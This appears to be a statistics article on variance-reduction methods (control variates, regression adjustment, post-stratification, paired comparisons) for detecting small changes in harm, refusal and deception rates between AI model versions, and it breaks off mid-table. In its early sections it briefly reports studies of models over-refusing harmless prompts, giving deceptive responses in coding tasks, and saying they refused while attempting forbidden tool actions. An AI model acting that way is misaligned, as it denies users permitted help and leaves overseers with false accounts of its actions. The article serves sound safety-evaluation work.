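# Variance Reduction for Detecting Small Safety Differences Between AI Model Versions

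## Why small safety differences need large samples

Variance reduction methods are statistical methods that give a more precise estimate from the same amount of data. Survey statisticians, clinical researchers and web companies have used them for decades. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use them when replacing one version of a model with another. The new version may refuse reasonable requests slightly more often than the old one, or mislead its users slightly less, and the developer would like to know before release. Detecting such a small difference without variance reduction may take thousands of labeled responses from each version. How much variance reduction can lower that number depends on why so many responses are needed.

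### The quantity to estimate

The version difference is the true rate of some outcome in the new version minus the true rate in the old one, over a stated population of prompts (the requests users send). A negative value means the outcome is rarer in the new version.

To calculate a rate, someone must first classify each response as a yes or a no. This is easy for refusals. Anthropic measures over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a version declines to answer. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), the rate on its consumer app was 0.59% for Claude Fable 5 and 0.34% for Claude Fable 5.1. For harmful completions, OpenAI checks in its GPT-5.6 system card whether the model produced anything that company policy disallows. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in software work, defines its deception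 rate as the share of responses classified as deceptive.

Each of these rates depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. Anthropic deliberately grades responses to harmful requests conservatively, so an answer discouraging drug use could still count against the model if it gave procedural detail. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that could use software tools, and scored separately whether a model refused in words and whether it attempted a forbidden action. Even with safety instructions in place, they found 219 runs in which a model did both, all of which an evaluator who read only the text would count as refusals.

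The choice of prompts can matter even more. GPT-5.5 gave deceptive responses to 2.50% of the "active deception" tasks in SWE-DeceptionBench and to 44.17% of the "passive deception" tasks. The same model would therefore have a deception rate of about 23% on an equal mix of the two, but under 7% on a mix of nine active tasks to one passive task. OpenAI builds its challenge set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to ordinary use, but the sample leaves out business customers and software developers, among others. A half-point difference between versions is hard to interpret without knowing which of these populations it refers to.

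### Standard error, false alarms and power

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random and collects one response to each. The observed harm rate will miss the true rate $p$ by some chance amount. The typical size of the miss, the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When two versions answer separate samples of $n$ prompts, their errors combine as squares, as Miller sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

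$$SE_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n}}$$

The evaluator can now make two kinds of mistake. The first is a false alarm, which means concluding that the versions differ when they do not. Evaluators conventionally accept a 5% false alarm rate, so they call a difference real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. This two-sided test suits a change of version because the new one may be worse as well as better. The second mistake is missing a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

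Observed differences scatter around the true one. For 80% of them to land beyond the 1.96 mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives the number of responses per version:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\right]}{(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})^2}$$

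Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 responses per version, or 9,340 in total. The term in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.000025. Their ratio is 595, which is multiplied by 7.85 to give the sample size per version. In a typical run of that size, the old version produces about 47 harmful responses and the new one about 23, so the comparison depends on only about 70 harmful responses.

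Because the difference enters the formula squared, smaller shifts get expensive quickly:

| Old rate | New rate | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 1.0% | 0.75% | 21,800 |
| 1.0% | 0.9% | 147,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,100 |

Anthropic's two over-refusal rates, 0.59% and 0.34%, would take about 11,600 harmless prompts per version to tell apart under the same rules.

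An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead solve the formula for the smallest difference that the test would detect with 80% power. For Cartagena and Teixeira, with about 252 runs per group, this was 10 to 13 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends setting the target at the smallest change that would alter the decision, regardless of the difference one hopes to report.

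A test that is too small can miss a real difference, and it can also exaggerate the differences it detects. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is 1.0% for the old version and 0.5% for the new one, and each version is tested on 250 prompts. The smallest fall that could be significant is from four harmful responses to none. Any significant fall would therefore appear to be at least 1.6 points, more than three times the real fall of 0.5 points.

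The formula also shows how an evaluation could use fewer responses. The required sample size is proportional to the variance in the bracket, which is the squared spread of the individual scores, so a method that cuts the variance by 40% also cuts the number of responses needed by 40%. The other terms offer less room for reduction, because evaluators can't change the true difference and few would want to accept more false alarms or less power.

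### What existing test suites can detect

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) tested how often eight widely used suites of safety prompts would detect this same fall in harm rate, from 1.0% to 0.5%. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite and measured power as the share that detected the fall. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two most widely cited collections of harmful requests, had power of 22.6% and 18.7%.

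These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaur used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and so has a lower threshold for significance. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per version with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test, as in the worked example. With a two-sided test, the power of the SafetyBench subset drops from 59% to about 47%.

The audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur took harm rates from published estimates and assumed the same rates for every suite, although XSTest consists of safe prompts and measures over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Changes in more common harms are easier to detect. Half of the suites have adequate power when the harm rate halves from 8% to 4%.

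Kaur shows that certifying a single model takes far fewer prompts than detecting a small difference between two. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts. Observing no harmful responses to 299 prompts is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ responses with none harmful. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the exact limit is 0.57% if no response is harmful.

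Comparing two versions is harder than certifying one because the evaluator subtracts one uncertain rate from another, and the difference is usually smaller than the larger rate. If neither version produces a harmful response on AdvBench, each has a harm rate below 0.57% with reasonable confidence, but one could still be several times as harmful as the other. Certification is also difficult. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5%, which is under the 1% limit, would get through 299 prompts without a harmful response only about 22% of the time. Certifying a harm rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts without a harmful response, more than any suite in the audit contains.

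### Three sources of error

Chance error comes partly from which prompts the evaluator happened to draw and partly from which response the model happened to generate, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Labelling adds a third source of error. More data reduces each of the three to a different degree.

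Miller writes the variance of an estimated rate as

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where $x$ is the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful response and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single responses around that probability. More prompts shrink both terms. Asking each prompt $K$ times divides only the $\sigma^2$ term by $K$ and leaves the other alone. In Miller's worked example, where the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

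For a yes-or-no outcome with one response per prompt, the two terms always add up to $p(1-p)$, which is why the sample-size formula could ignore the split. Real models fall between two extremes, which can be illustrated by two models that each have a harm rate of 1%. The first always fails on the same 1% of prompts, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. A single pass through a test set gives much the same result for both. Running the same prompts ten times adds no new information about the first model, but for the second it is as good as testing ten times as many prompts.

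Miller advises against removing generation noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot reduce.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, encountered both kinds of noise in a single refusal test. They were training the small model Qwen3-8B on its own output, and a test with ten prompts seemed to show its refusal rate falling by 10 points. With fifty prompts, each asked four times, the effect disappeared. Because responses to the same prompt resemble one another, the standard error for these two hundred responses was 4.4 to 5.7 points, rather than the 3.2 to 3.5 points calculated by treating them as independent. Xu and colleagues also repeated the larger test three times on the same saved models from one training method.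 The measured changes in refusal rate were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant. The test could not detect changes smaller than 9 to 12 points, and they recommend using more prompts because more samples per prompt would not be enough.

Prompts can also resemble one another, because test authors often write them from templates or translate one question into several languages. Related prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so Kaur applies the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family of related prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the required sample in the worked example from 4,670 responses to nearly 8,900.

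Whether the choice of test prompts counts as a source of error depends on what the test is meant to measure. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer about to release a model cares about prompts that nobody has written yet, so the error estimate has to include prompt noise. If the test prompts come from the wrong population, adding more of the same kind will not correct the resulting bias.

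A gold label is the judgment that an evaluator treats as the truth about a response, usually made by an expert or agreed on by several people. Gold labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most large tests instead use a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels responses automatically. A large sample averages out a judge's occasional random errors, but not its consistent ones. For example, a judge that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will put a model with a true harm rate of 1% at about 2%, however many responses it labels. If the judge errs more on one version than on the other, the measured difference between the versions will also be biased. Judging more responses makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias, and measuring the bias requires gold labels.

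A judge that is too unreliable to replace gold labels can still be useful alongside them. Its score is an auxiliary signal, meaning a cheaper measurement that is related to the outcome. Other examples are the prompt's category and an earlier version's result on the same prompt. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in the population concern weapons, but 13% of those in the gold-labelled sample do, and that harmful responses are more common in this category. The observed harm rate is then probably a little too high, and the evaluator can correct for the imbalance without buying another label.

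## Mathematical results on control variates, regression adjustment and post-stratification

To correct for an excess of weapons prompts in a labelled sample, an evaluator needs to know how much the harm rate differs between weapons prompts and other prompts. Suppose the harm rate is 4% on weapons prompts and 0.67% on all others. Weapons prompts make up 10% of the population, so the overall rate is 1%. If they make up 13% of the labelled sample, the expected rate in the sample is 1.1%. The evaluator should subtract 0.1 percentage points, which is the 3-point excess of weapons prompts multiplied by the 3.33-point gap in harm rates.

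Control variates, regression adjustment and post-stratification all make a subtraction of this kind. They differ mainly in how they set its size.

### The control-variate estimator

Let $Y$ be 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $X$ be an auxiliary signal whose population mean $\mu$ the evaluator already knows. From $n$ randomly drawn prompts, the evaluator computes the two sample means and subtracts a multiple $\theta$ of the signal's deviation from its known mean:

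$$\hat r_\theta=\bar Y-\theta(\bar X-\mu)$$

Over repeated samples $\bar X$ averages $\mu$, so the subtracted term averages zero. Any fixed $\theta$ therefore leaves the estimate centred on the true harm rate. The choice of $\theta$ affects only the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\theta\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)+\theta^2\operatorname{Var}(X)\right]$$

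This is a quadratic in $\theta$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best multiple, $\theta^*=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$, which is also the slope of a regression of $Y$ on $X$. Putting $\theta^*$ back into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_{\theta^*})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signal and the outcome. The required sample shrinks by the same factor. Applied to the fall in harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, which takes 4,670 responses per version without any adjustment, the savings are:

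| Correlation | Variance removed | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 4,250 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3,500 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2,380 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 890 |

The share of variance removed by adjustment is the square of the correlation, so weakly correlated variables help very little. For example, weapons prompts are six times as likely as others to draw a harmful response, but the correlation between category and harm is only 0.10. Adjusting for category therefore removes 1% of the variance and saves about 47 responses out of 4,670.

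The evaluator does not need to know $\mu$ exactly if the signal is easy to measure. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, describes a 1937 study that estimated the average surface area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing leaves was quicker than measuring their area, so the researcher weighed every leaf, measured the area of a small sample, and corrected the sample's average area for any difference between its average weight and that of all the leaves. Similarly, an evaluator can classify many prompts by topic and label responses to only some of them. If $N$ prompts have the signal and $n$ of those also have labels, the adjustment removes a share $\rho^2(1-n/N)$ of the variance. With ten times as many classified prompts as labelled ones, the evaluator gets 90% of the reduction that knowing $\mu$ exactly would give.

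A badly chosen multiple can increase the variance of the estimate. If the evaluator uses $c$ times the best multiple, the variance factor becomes $1-\rho^2+\rho^2(c-1)^2$. At $c=2$ the adjustment no longer reduces the variance, and at larger values of $c$ it increases it. At a correlation of 0.5, using three times the best multiple raises the variance by 75%.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, encountered this with a control variate that is popular in language-model training. They estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible texts, between a small model before and after fine-tuning on positive film reviews. The control variate has a mean of zero, and its usual multiple is 1. With that multiple, the standard deviation of the estimate rose from 0.16 to 2.54, because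 some texts were likely under the original model but very rare under the tuned one, which gave the control variate very high variance. The calculation also became numerically unstable and produced an average of 6.28, while the other methods gave 6.76. With the best multiple, estimated from 1,000 samples, the standard deviation returned to 0.16, no visible reduction from its value without the control variate.

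Estimating the multiple from the data is therefore much safer than guessing it, and in large samples it adds almost no error. The added error is the error in the estimated multiple times the error in $\bar X$. Each of these shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so their product shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and soon becomes negligible compared with the ordinary standard error.

### The same correction in a comparison of two versions

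To compare two versions, an evaluator can assign each prompt at random to one of them. The population mean of the signal then drops out, because each group of prompts serves as the benchmark for the other:

$$\hat\delta_\theta=(\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\bar Y_{\text{old}})-\theta(\bar X_{\text{new}}-\bar X_{\text{old}})$$

Random assignment gives the two groups the same expected signal, so the subtracted term again averages zero. If the signal has the same relation to the outcome in both versions, the best multiple again reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value.

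Regression adjustment produces exactly this estimator and is a convenient way to choose $\theta$. The evaluator regresses the label on the signal and on an indicator that is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old. The coefficient on the indicator equals the raw difference minus $\theta$ times the difference in average signal, where $\theta$ is the fitted slope on the signal.

Post-stratification divides the prompts into groups after the test. The evaluator computes the version difference within each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all prompts. For example, if weapons prompts are 10% of all prompts and the rest form a second group, the adjusted difference is 0.10 times the difference on weapons prompts plus 0.90 times the difference on the rest. These weights apply even if one version happened to receive more weapons prompts.

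Post-stratification is also a regression. If the signals are indicators for group membership and the evaluator fits a separate regression for each version, each regression predicts the observed harm rate of the group a prompt belongs to. Averaging the predictions over all prompts weights those rates by group size, and subtracting one version's average from the other's gives the post-stratified difference. The regressions don't need to assume linearity, because each group has its own mean.

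*Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012) calculates how much variance post-stratification adds in finite samples. Post-stratification removes the variance that comes from differences in average outcome between groups. It also adds some, because chance decides how many prompts from each group go to each version, and an uneven split makes that group's estimate noisier. The added variance, as a share of the variance, is approximately the number of groups divided by the total number of prompts. In a test with 9,340 prompts, it is negligible with two groups but about 1% with a hundred, enough to cancel the gain from the weapons category.

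The variance penalty from post-stratification grows as the groups get smaller. When Miratrix and colleagues used a variable unrelated to the outcome to divide subjects into groups of ten, post-stratification had about 15% more variance than a plain comparison. Larger experiments did not reduce this penalty because the groups stayed the same size. In a simulation with 200 subjects and a relevant variable, variance was lowest with five groups. As the number of groups increased, variance fell sharply at first, levelled off and then rose.

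An evaluator can also stratify in advance, by fixing how many prompts from each group go to each version. Miratrix and colleagues found that this is only slightly more precise than post-stratifying. The difference in variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, while the variance itself shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With thousands of prompts and a few large groups, an evaluator who post-stratifies therefore loses very little precision by not having stratified in advance. However, Li (2025) argues in *Bridging Stratification and Regression Adjustment* that stratification protects against errors in a later regression adjustment, because it prevents some of the imbalance that the regression would otherwise have to correct.

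### Freedman's objections

Researchers had been using regression to adjust the results of randomised experiments for decades when the statistician David Freedman criticised the practice in two papers. In *On regression adjustments to experimental data*, Freedman (2008) argued that random assignment does not justify the regression model, so "almost anything can happen."

The usual model assumes that a treatment adds the same amount to every subject's outcome and that the signal has a linear effect. Freedman dropped both assumptions and used a framework that Jerzy Neyman had proposed in 1923. In a model comparison, this means each prompt has two fixed labels, one it would receive under the old version and one under the new, and the evaluator sees only one of them. Only the assignment of prompts to versions is random, so Freedman studied how the regression estimate behaves over all possible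 assignments.

Freedman found that regression adjustment can go wrong in three ways. It can reduce precision, even in a very large experiment with a signal that predicts the outcome. The standard error from ordinary regression software can be too large or too small. The estimate is also biased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

The standard-error problem is easiest to see with three treatments. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, compared treatments A and C in an experiment where half the subjects received a third treatment, B. The true variance of the estimated difference was $6/n$, but the regression formula gave $8/n$. When Freedman reduced the spread of outcomes under B, the true variance stayed at $6/n$ but the formula gave $5/n$. The outcomes under B affect the estimated variance, even though they are irrelevant to the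 difference between A and C, because the regression assumes that all three groups have the same spread and estimates it from all of them.

That assumption fails when two versions have different harm rates, because the variance of a yes-or-no label depends on the rate.

To show the bias, Freedman constructed a trial with six subjects, of whom one received A, one received B and four received C. The effect of B relative to A was +1 for every subject, but the regression estimate of that effect averaged −1.39 over all possible assignments. A safety test would use far more than six prompts, but the example proves that random assignment alone does not make the adjusted estimate unbiased.

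Freedman also considered yes-or-no outcomes, for which many analysts would use logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Random assignment does not justify that model either, and its estimate of the odds ratio can be severely biased. Freedman suggested that linear regression may be safer for analysts who do adjust. For any experiment, Freedman advised reporting the raw rates first and explaining any regression result that differs from them.

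### Lin's reply

Lin accepted Freedman's framework and showed that in large samples the problems are either small or easy to fix. The loss of precision comes from forcing both treatments to share one slope. Lin fixes this by adding treatment-by-covariate interactions to the regression, so that each treatment has its own slope.

In an example from Lin, a shared slope gives the wrong correction for each group but the right correction for the difference between them. Suppose a one-unit rise in the signal goes with a rise in the outcome of 10 under treatment A and 2 under treatment B. The groups are equal in size, and by chance A's average signal is one unit below the overall mean and B's is one unit above. The right correction adds 10 to A's average outcome and subtracts 2 from B's, which moves the difference by 12. A shared slope would be about 6, so it adds 6 to A's average and subtracts 6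 from B's, which also moves the difference by 12.

Now suppose A has nine times as many subjects as B. If A's average signal is one unit below the overall mean, B's must be nine units above. The right correction adds 10 to A and subtracts 18 from B, a total of 28. The shared slope is now about 9.2, because most of the data come from A. The regression also applies this slope to B's large imbalance, so it moves the difference by 92 instead of 28.

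With separate slopes, Lin proved, this cannot happen in large samples. Let $N$ be the total number of prompts, $p$ the share that go to the new version, and $Q_{\text{new}}$ and $Q_{\text{old}}$ the two slopes. Compared with no adjustment, the variance falls by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{N\,p(1-p)},\qquad E=(X-\mu)\left[(1-p)Q_{\text{new}}+pQ_{\text{old}}\right]$$

A variance is never negative, so the adjustment either helps or makes no difference. The advantage of separate slopes over a shared one is

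$$\frac{(2p-1)^2\operatorname{Var}(D)}{N\,p(1-p)},\qquad D=(X-\mu)(Q_{\text{new}}-Q_{\text{old}})$$

which is zero when the groups are equal or the slopes are the same. Neither result requires the true relation to be a straight line.

Lin tested this on a simulated experiment designed to be hard for regression. The true relation was exponential, and the best-fitting slopes had opposite signs, 1.06 for A and −0.73 for B. Over 40,000 random assignments of 1,000 subjects, the standard deviations of the estimates, multiplied by 1,000, were:

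| Share assigned to A | No adjustment | Shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93 | 171 | 81 |
| 60% | 49 | 73 | 50 |
| 50% | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| 40% | 78 | 80 | 59 |
| 25% | 142 | 180 | 99 |

At a 75% share, the shared slope nearly doubled the standard deviation, while separate slopes reduced it by 13%. At 60%, the two separate corrections roughly cancelled each other, so they did not reduce the standard deviation. The estimated bias of either adjustment never exceeded 6 on the same scale.

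Two versions of one language model should be a much easier case than this, since a topic that draws more harmful responses from the old version will usually draw more from the new one too. In an offline test, the evaluator can also split the prompts equally, which removes the difference between shared and separate slopes in large samples. Freedman proved that the ordinary adjustment cannot reduce large-sample precision with two equal groups, though many summaries of his critique left this out. Separate slopes matter more when a developer gives a new version only a small share of traffic, or when a single regression covers three or more versions, because a shared slope can then reduce precision even with equal groups.

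Lin recommended the Huber–White or "sandwich" formula for the standard errors. It uses the size of each observation's own prediction error, so it does not assume a common spread. In large samples under Neyman's framework, the resulting standard errors are either correct or somewhat too large. The formula needs one modification in a safety evaluation, where the prompts are usually a sample from a wider population. With separate slopes, it treats the average signal among the test prompts as fixed and so leaves out how much that average would vary between samples. This omission matters only if the difference between versions varies with the signal. An evaluator who knows the mix of prompts in real traffic can avoid the problem by weighting to that mix instead.

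The evaluator subtracts each signal's overall mean from its values, then regresses the label on the version indicator, the centred signals and their products with the indicator. The coefficient on the indicator is the adjusted version difference. In *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, a guest post on a World Bank blog, Lin advises keeping the number of signals much smaller than the size of the smallest group, and calls Freedman's "almost anything can happen" too nihilistic.

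### Why random assignment protects the answer

A regression can fit the data badly and still give a sound estimate of the version difference. Suppose the regression fits a function $f$ of the signals $X$. The adjustment takes the average of $f(X)$ among the new version's prompts, subtracts the average among the old version's, and subtracts the result from the raw difference. Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, point out that random assignment gives both groups the same expected value of $f(X)$ for any function $f$. If $f$ predicts harm poorly, the adjustment removes little noise, but it does not move the estimate towards a wrong value in large samples.

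*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) derives the same protection by treating Lin's regression as a special case of doubly robust estimation. A doubly robust method predicts the outcome of every prompt under each version, averages the predictions for each version, and corrects the averages using the prediction errors on the prompts that version answered. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the outcome predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. The evaluator sets the assignment probabilities in a randomised test, so they are right by design. The predictions can therefore come from more complex models than a linear regression, including machine-learning models.

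A small bias remains if the evaluator fits $f$ to the same data as the comparison, because the fitted slope then depends partly on which prompts went to which version. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error but divides this bias by four. Lin notes in the second part of the blog post *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments* that many standard statistical methods have a bias of this kind. The bias disappears if the evaluator chooses the multiple beforehand from outside data. For example, results from earlier versions can supply a fixed prediction of harm for each prompt. Lin and Crespo describe a similar practice in industry, where companies train a model on historical data before the experiment starts.

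The raw difference is unbiased over all possible assignments, but the evaluator has only one. If the new version happened to receive far more weapons prompts than the old one, the raw difference will probably make the new version look too harmful. Miratrix and colleagues showed that, given how many prompts of each type each version received, the post-stratified estimate is still unbiased and the raw difference generally is not.

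The large-sample condition is hard to meet when the outcome is rare. In the worked example, only about 70 of the 9,340 responses are harmful, and a regression on twenty topics would divide those 70 into very small groups. If a topic has twenty prompts per version and no harmful responses, the regression predicts a harm rate of exactly zero for that topic and makes no errors on it, so the sandwich formula assigns the topic no uncertainty. Lin warns that the formula can underestimate uncertainty when a few observations strongly influence the fit.

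Lin checks this by holding the outcomes fixed, randomly reassigning the subjects to groups many times, and seeing whether the confidence intervals contain zero as often as they should. An evaluator can do the same by shuffling the version labels. This tests the method in a case where the true difference is zero by construction.

The protection covers only signals that the choice of version cannot affect, such as the topic of a prompt. Adjusting for something the new version has changed, such as the length of its answers, can remove part of the real difference. Random assignment also does not stop an evaluator from trying many sets of signals and reporting the most welcome result. Lin considers this danger and the greater transparency of raw rates the best reasons to side with Freedman. They are also good reasons to choose the signals before seeing the labels and to publish the raw difference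 beside the adjusted one.

### Adjustment as an added term with mean zero

Web companies arrived at the same estimator from the control-variate side. CUPED is the standard industry method for adjusting an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to one of two versions of a product, with data from before the test began. Ten years after its introduction, Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, argued that many practitioners misunderstand it as a regression model. They describe it as taking any estimate $\hat\delta$ of the difference and adding a multiple of some quantity $\hat\delta_0$ whose expected value is zero:

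$$\hat\delta^*=\hat\delta+\theta\hat\delta_0$$

Adding such a term introduces no bias, and the best multiple leaves a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta)\left(1-\operatorname{Corr}(\hat\delta,\hat\delta_0)^2\right)$$

Subtracting a suitable multiple of any mean-zero quantity from an estimate reduces its variance, provided the two are correlated. Such quantities are easy to find, because any difference between two randomised groups that existed before the test is due to chance, whether in averages, percentiles or anything else.

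This approach is more flexible than regression because it uses the correlation between two summary statistics, without reference to individual users or prompts. Suppose a developer measures harmful responses per conversation turn in a test that assigns whole users to versions. Some users take two turns and others two hundred, so the rate is a ratio of two totals, which is awkward to model with a regression that has one outcome per user. The developer can still calculate the same ratio for both groups from the month before the test and use the difference between them as $\hat\delta_0$.

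For simple averages, Deng and colleagues show that CUPED with the best multiple matches Lin's regression with separate slopes in large samples. The best multiple gives more weight to the covariance between signal and outcome in the smaller group, because that group's averages are noisier and need more correction. A regression with a shared slope instead gives more weight to the larger group, which is the mistake in Lin's nine-to-one example.

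The formula gives the best multiple of one chosen term, but a different term built from the same signals might correlate better with the estimate. For instance, if harm is common among very short and very long prompts but rare in between, prompt length could have no correlation with harm, while a function of length that is high at both ends would predict it well.

The best function of the signals is the average outcome for prompts with the same signal values, because no other function leaves smaller prediction errors. With equal groups, the evaluator would average this quantity over the two versions. The remaining variance comes from differences in outcomes among prompts with identical signals, plus a usually minor term for how much the version difference varies across kinds of prompts.

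The most detailed signal possible would identify the prompt and give its exact probability of drawing a harmful response. This would remove the prompt noise but leave the generation noise.

### The limit for rare outcomes

In many ordinary experiments, the available signals predict the outcome only weakly. Lin re-analysed a trial of financial incentives with 157 male students at a Canadian university. Adjusting first-year grades for high-school grades reduced the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146, a 15% cut in variance. Lin also cites a review of eight social experiments in which the signals explained more than 30% of the variance only for standardised test scores and medical costs, and only when they included an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

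For rare harms, the variance that prompt information can explain also has a mathematical limit. Let $h$ be the probability that a prompt draws a harmful response, let $r$ be the average of $h$ over all prompts, and suppose $h$ never exceeds $m$. The total variance of the labels is $r(1-r)$. Prompt information could explain only the variance of $h$ across prompts, $\mathbb{E}[h^2]-r^2$.

Since $h$ is never more than $m$, $h^2$ is never more than $mh$, and the average of $h^2$ is at most $mr$. The explainable variance is therefore at most $mr-r^2=r(m-r)$. Dividing by the total variance gives the largest share that any use of prompt information can remove:

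$$\frac{r(m-r)}{r(1-r)}=\frac{m-r}{1-r}$$

If the harm rate is 1% and no prompt has a harm probability above 10%, the limit is $0.09/0.99$, or about 9%. The requirement of 4,670 responses per version falls only to about 4,250. Reaching this limit would take an unusual population, in which one prompt in ten has a harm probability of exactly 10%, all the others have a probability of zero, and the evaluator knows which are which. A better prediction model cannot exceed the limit, because the limit already assumes perfect knowledge of every prompt's probability.

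When $r$ is small the limit is close to $m$ itself, so the most that prompt information can save is roughly the harm probability of the worst prompt:

| Highest harm probability of any prompt | Most variance removable at a 1% harm rate | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4,480 |
| 10% | 9% | 4,250 |
| 20% | 19% | 3,770 |
| 50% | 49% | 2,360 |

Over-refusal can be just as rare. Telling Anthropic's two rates apart takes 11,600 prompts per version. If no harmless prompt had more than a 10% chance of being refused, perfect prompt information would reduce that number only to about 10,500.

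Adjustment can remove much more of the variance when refusal rates are nearer 50%, as they might be on a set of deliberately borderline requests. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance of the refusal probability across prompts is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.25, so adjusting for which half a prompt belongs to removes 64% of the variance. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 50% to 48% would take about 9,800 responses per version without adjustment and about 3,500 with it. Adjustment could remove the same 64% at a harm rate of 1% only if some prompts drew harmful responses at least 64% of the time.

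The limit does not apply to signals that depend on the response. A judge scores the response itself, so its score can also account for variation from random generation. However, the judge may make different errors on the new version's responses.

The limit also allows large savings on rare harms concentrated in a few prompts. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, $m$ equals $r$ and prompt information cannot reduce the variance. If it instead always fails on the same 1% of prompts, $m$ is 100% and prompt information could in principle remove all of the variance. A topic label would be far too coarse to identify those prompts, but the old version's response to each prompt might.

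## Re-analyses of test records when both versions answer the same prompts

When both versions of a model answer the same prompts, the evaluator can use the old version's response to each prompt as extra information about the new version's. This is called pairing, and it usually requires no extra testing because most developers run every version through the same test set. But an evaluator who compares only the two overall rates, using the formula for separate samples, gets no benefit from pairing. Several researchers have used question-by-question records of old tests to calculate how much precision this loses.

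### The variance of a paired difference

For each prompt, let $D$ be the new version's label minus the old version's. $D$ is −1 if only the old version's response was harmful, +1 if only the new version's was, and 0 if the labels agree. The average of $D$ equals the new version's harm rate minus the old version's, so pairing changes only the standard error of the estimate.

A flip is a prompt on which the two labels differ. Since $D^2$ is 1 on every flip and 0 elsewhere, its average is the flip rate $f$. Writing $\delta$ for the version difference, the variance is

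$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=f-\delta^2$$

The same quantity can be written as the variance for separate samples minus a correction:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{new}})$$

Pairing therefore helps if the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the number of prompts is $n=7.85\,(f-\delta^2)/\delta^2$. For the fall in harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, it depends on how the failures overlap:

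| Harmful under old only | Harmful under new only | Harmful under both | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | 0% | 0.50% | 1,560 |
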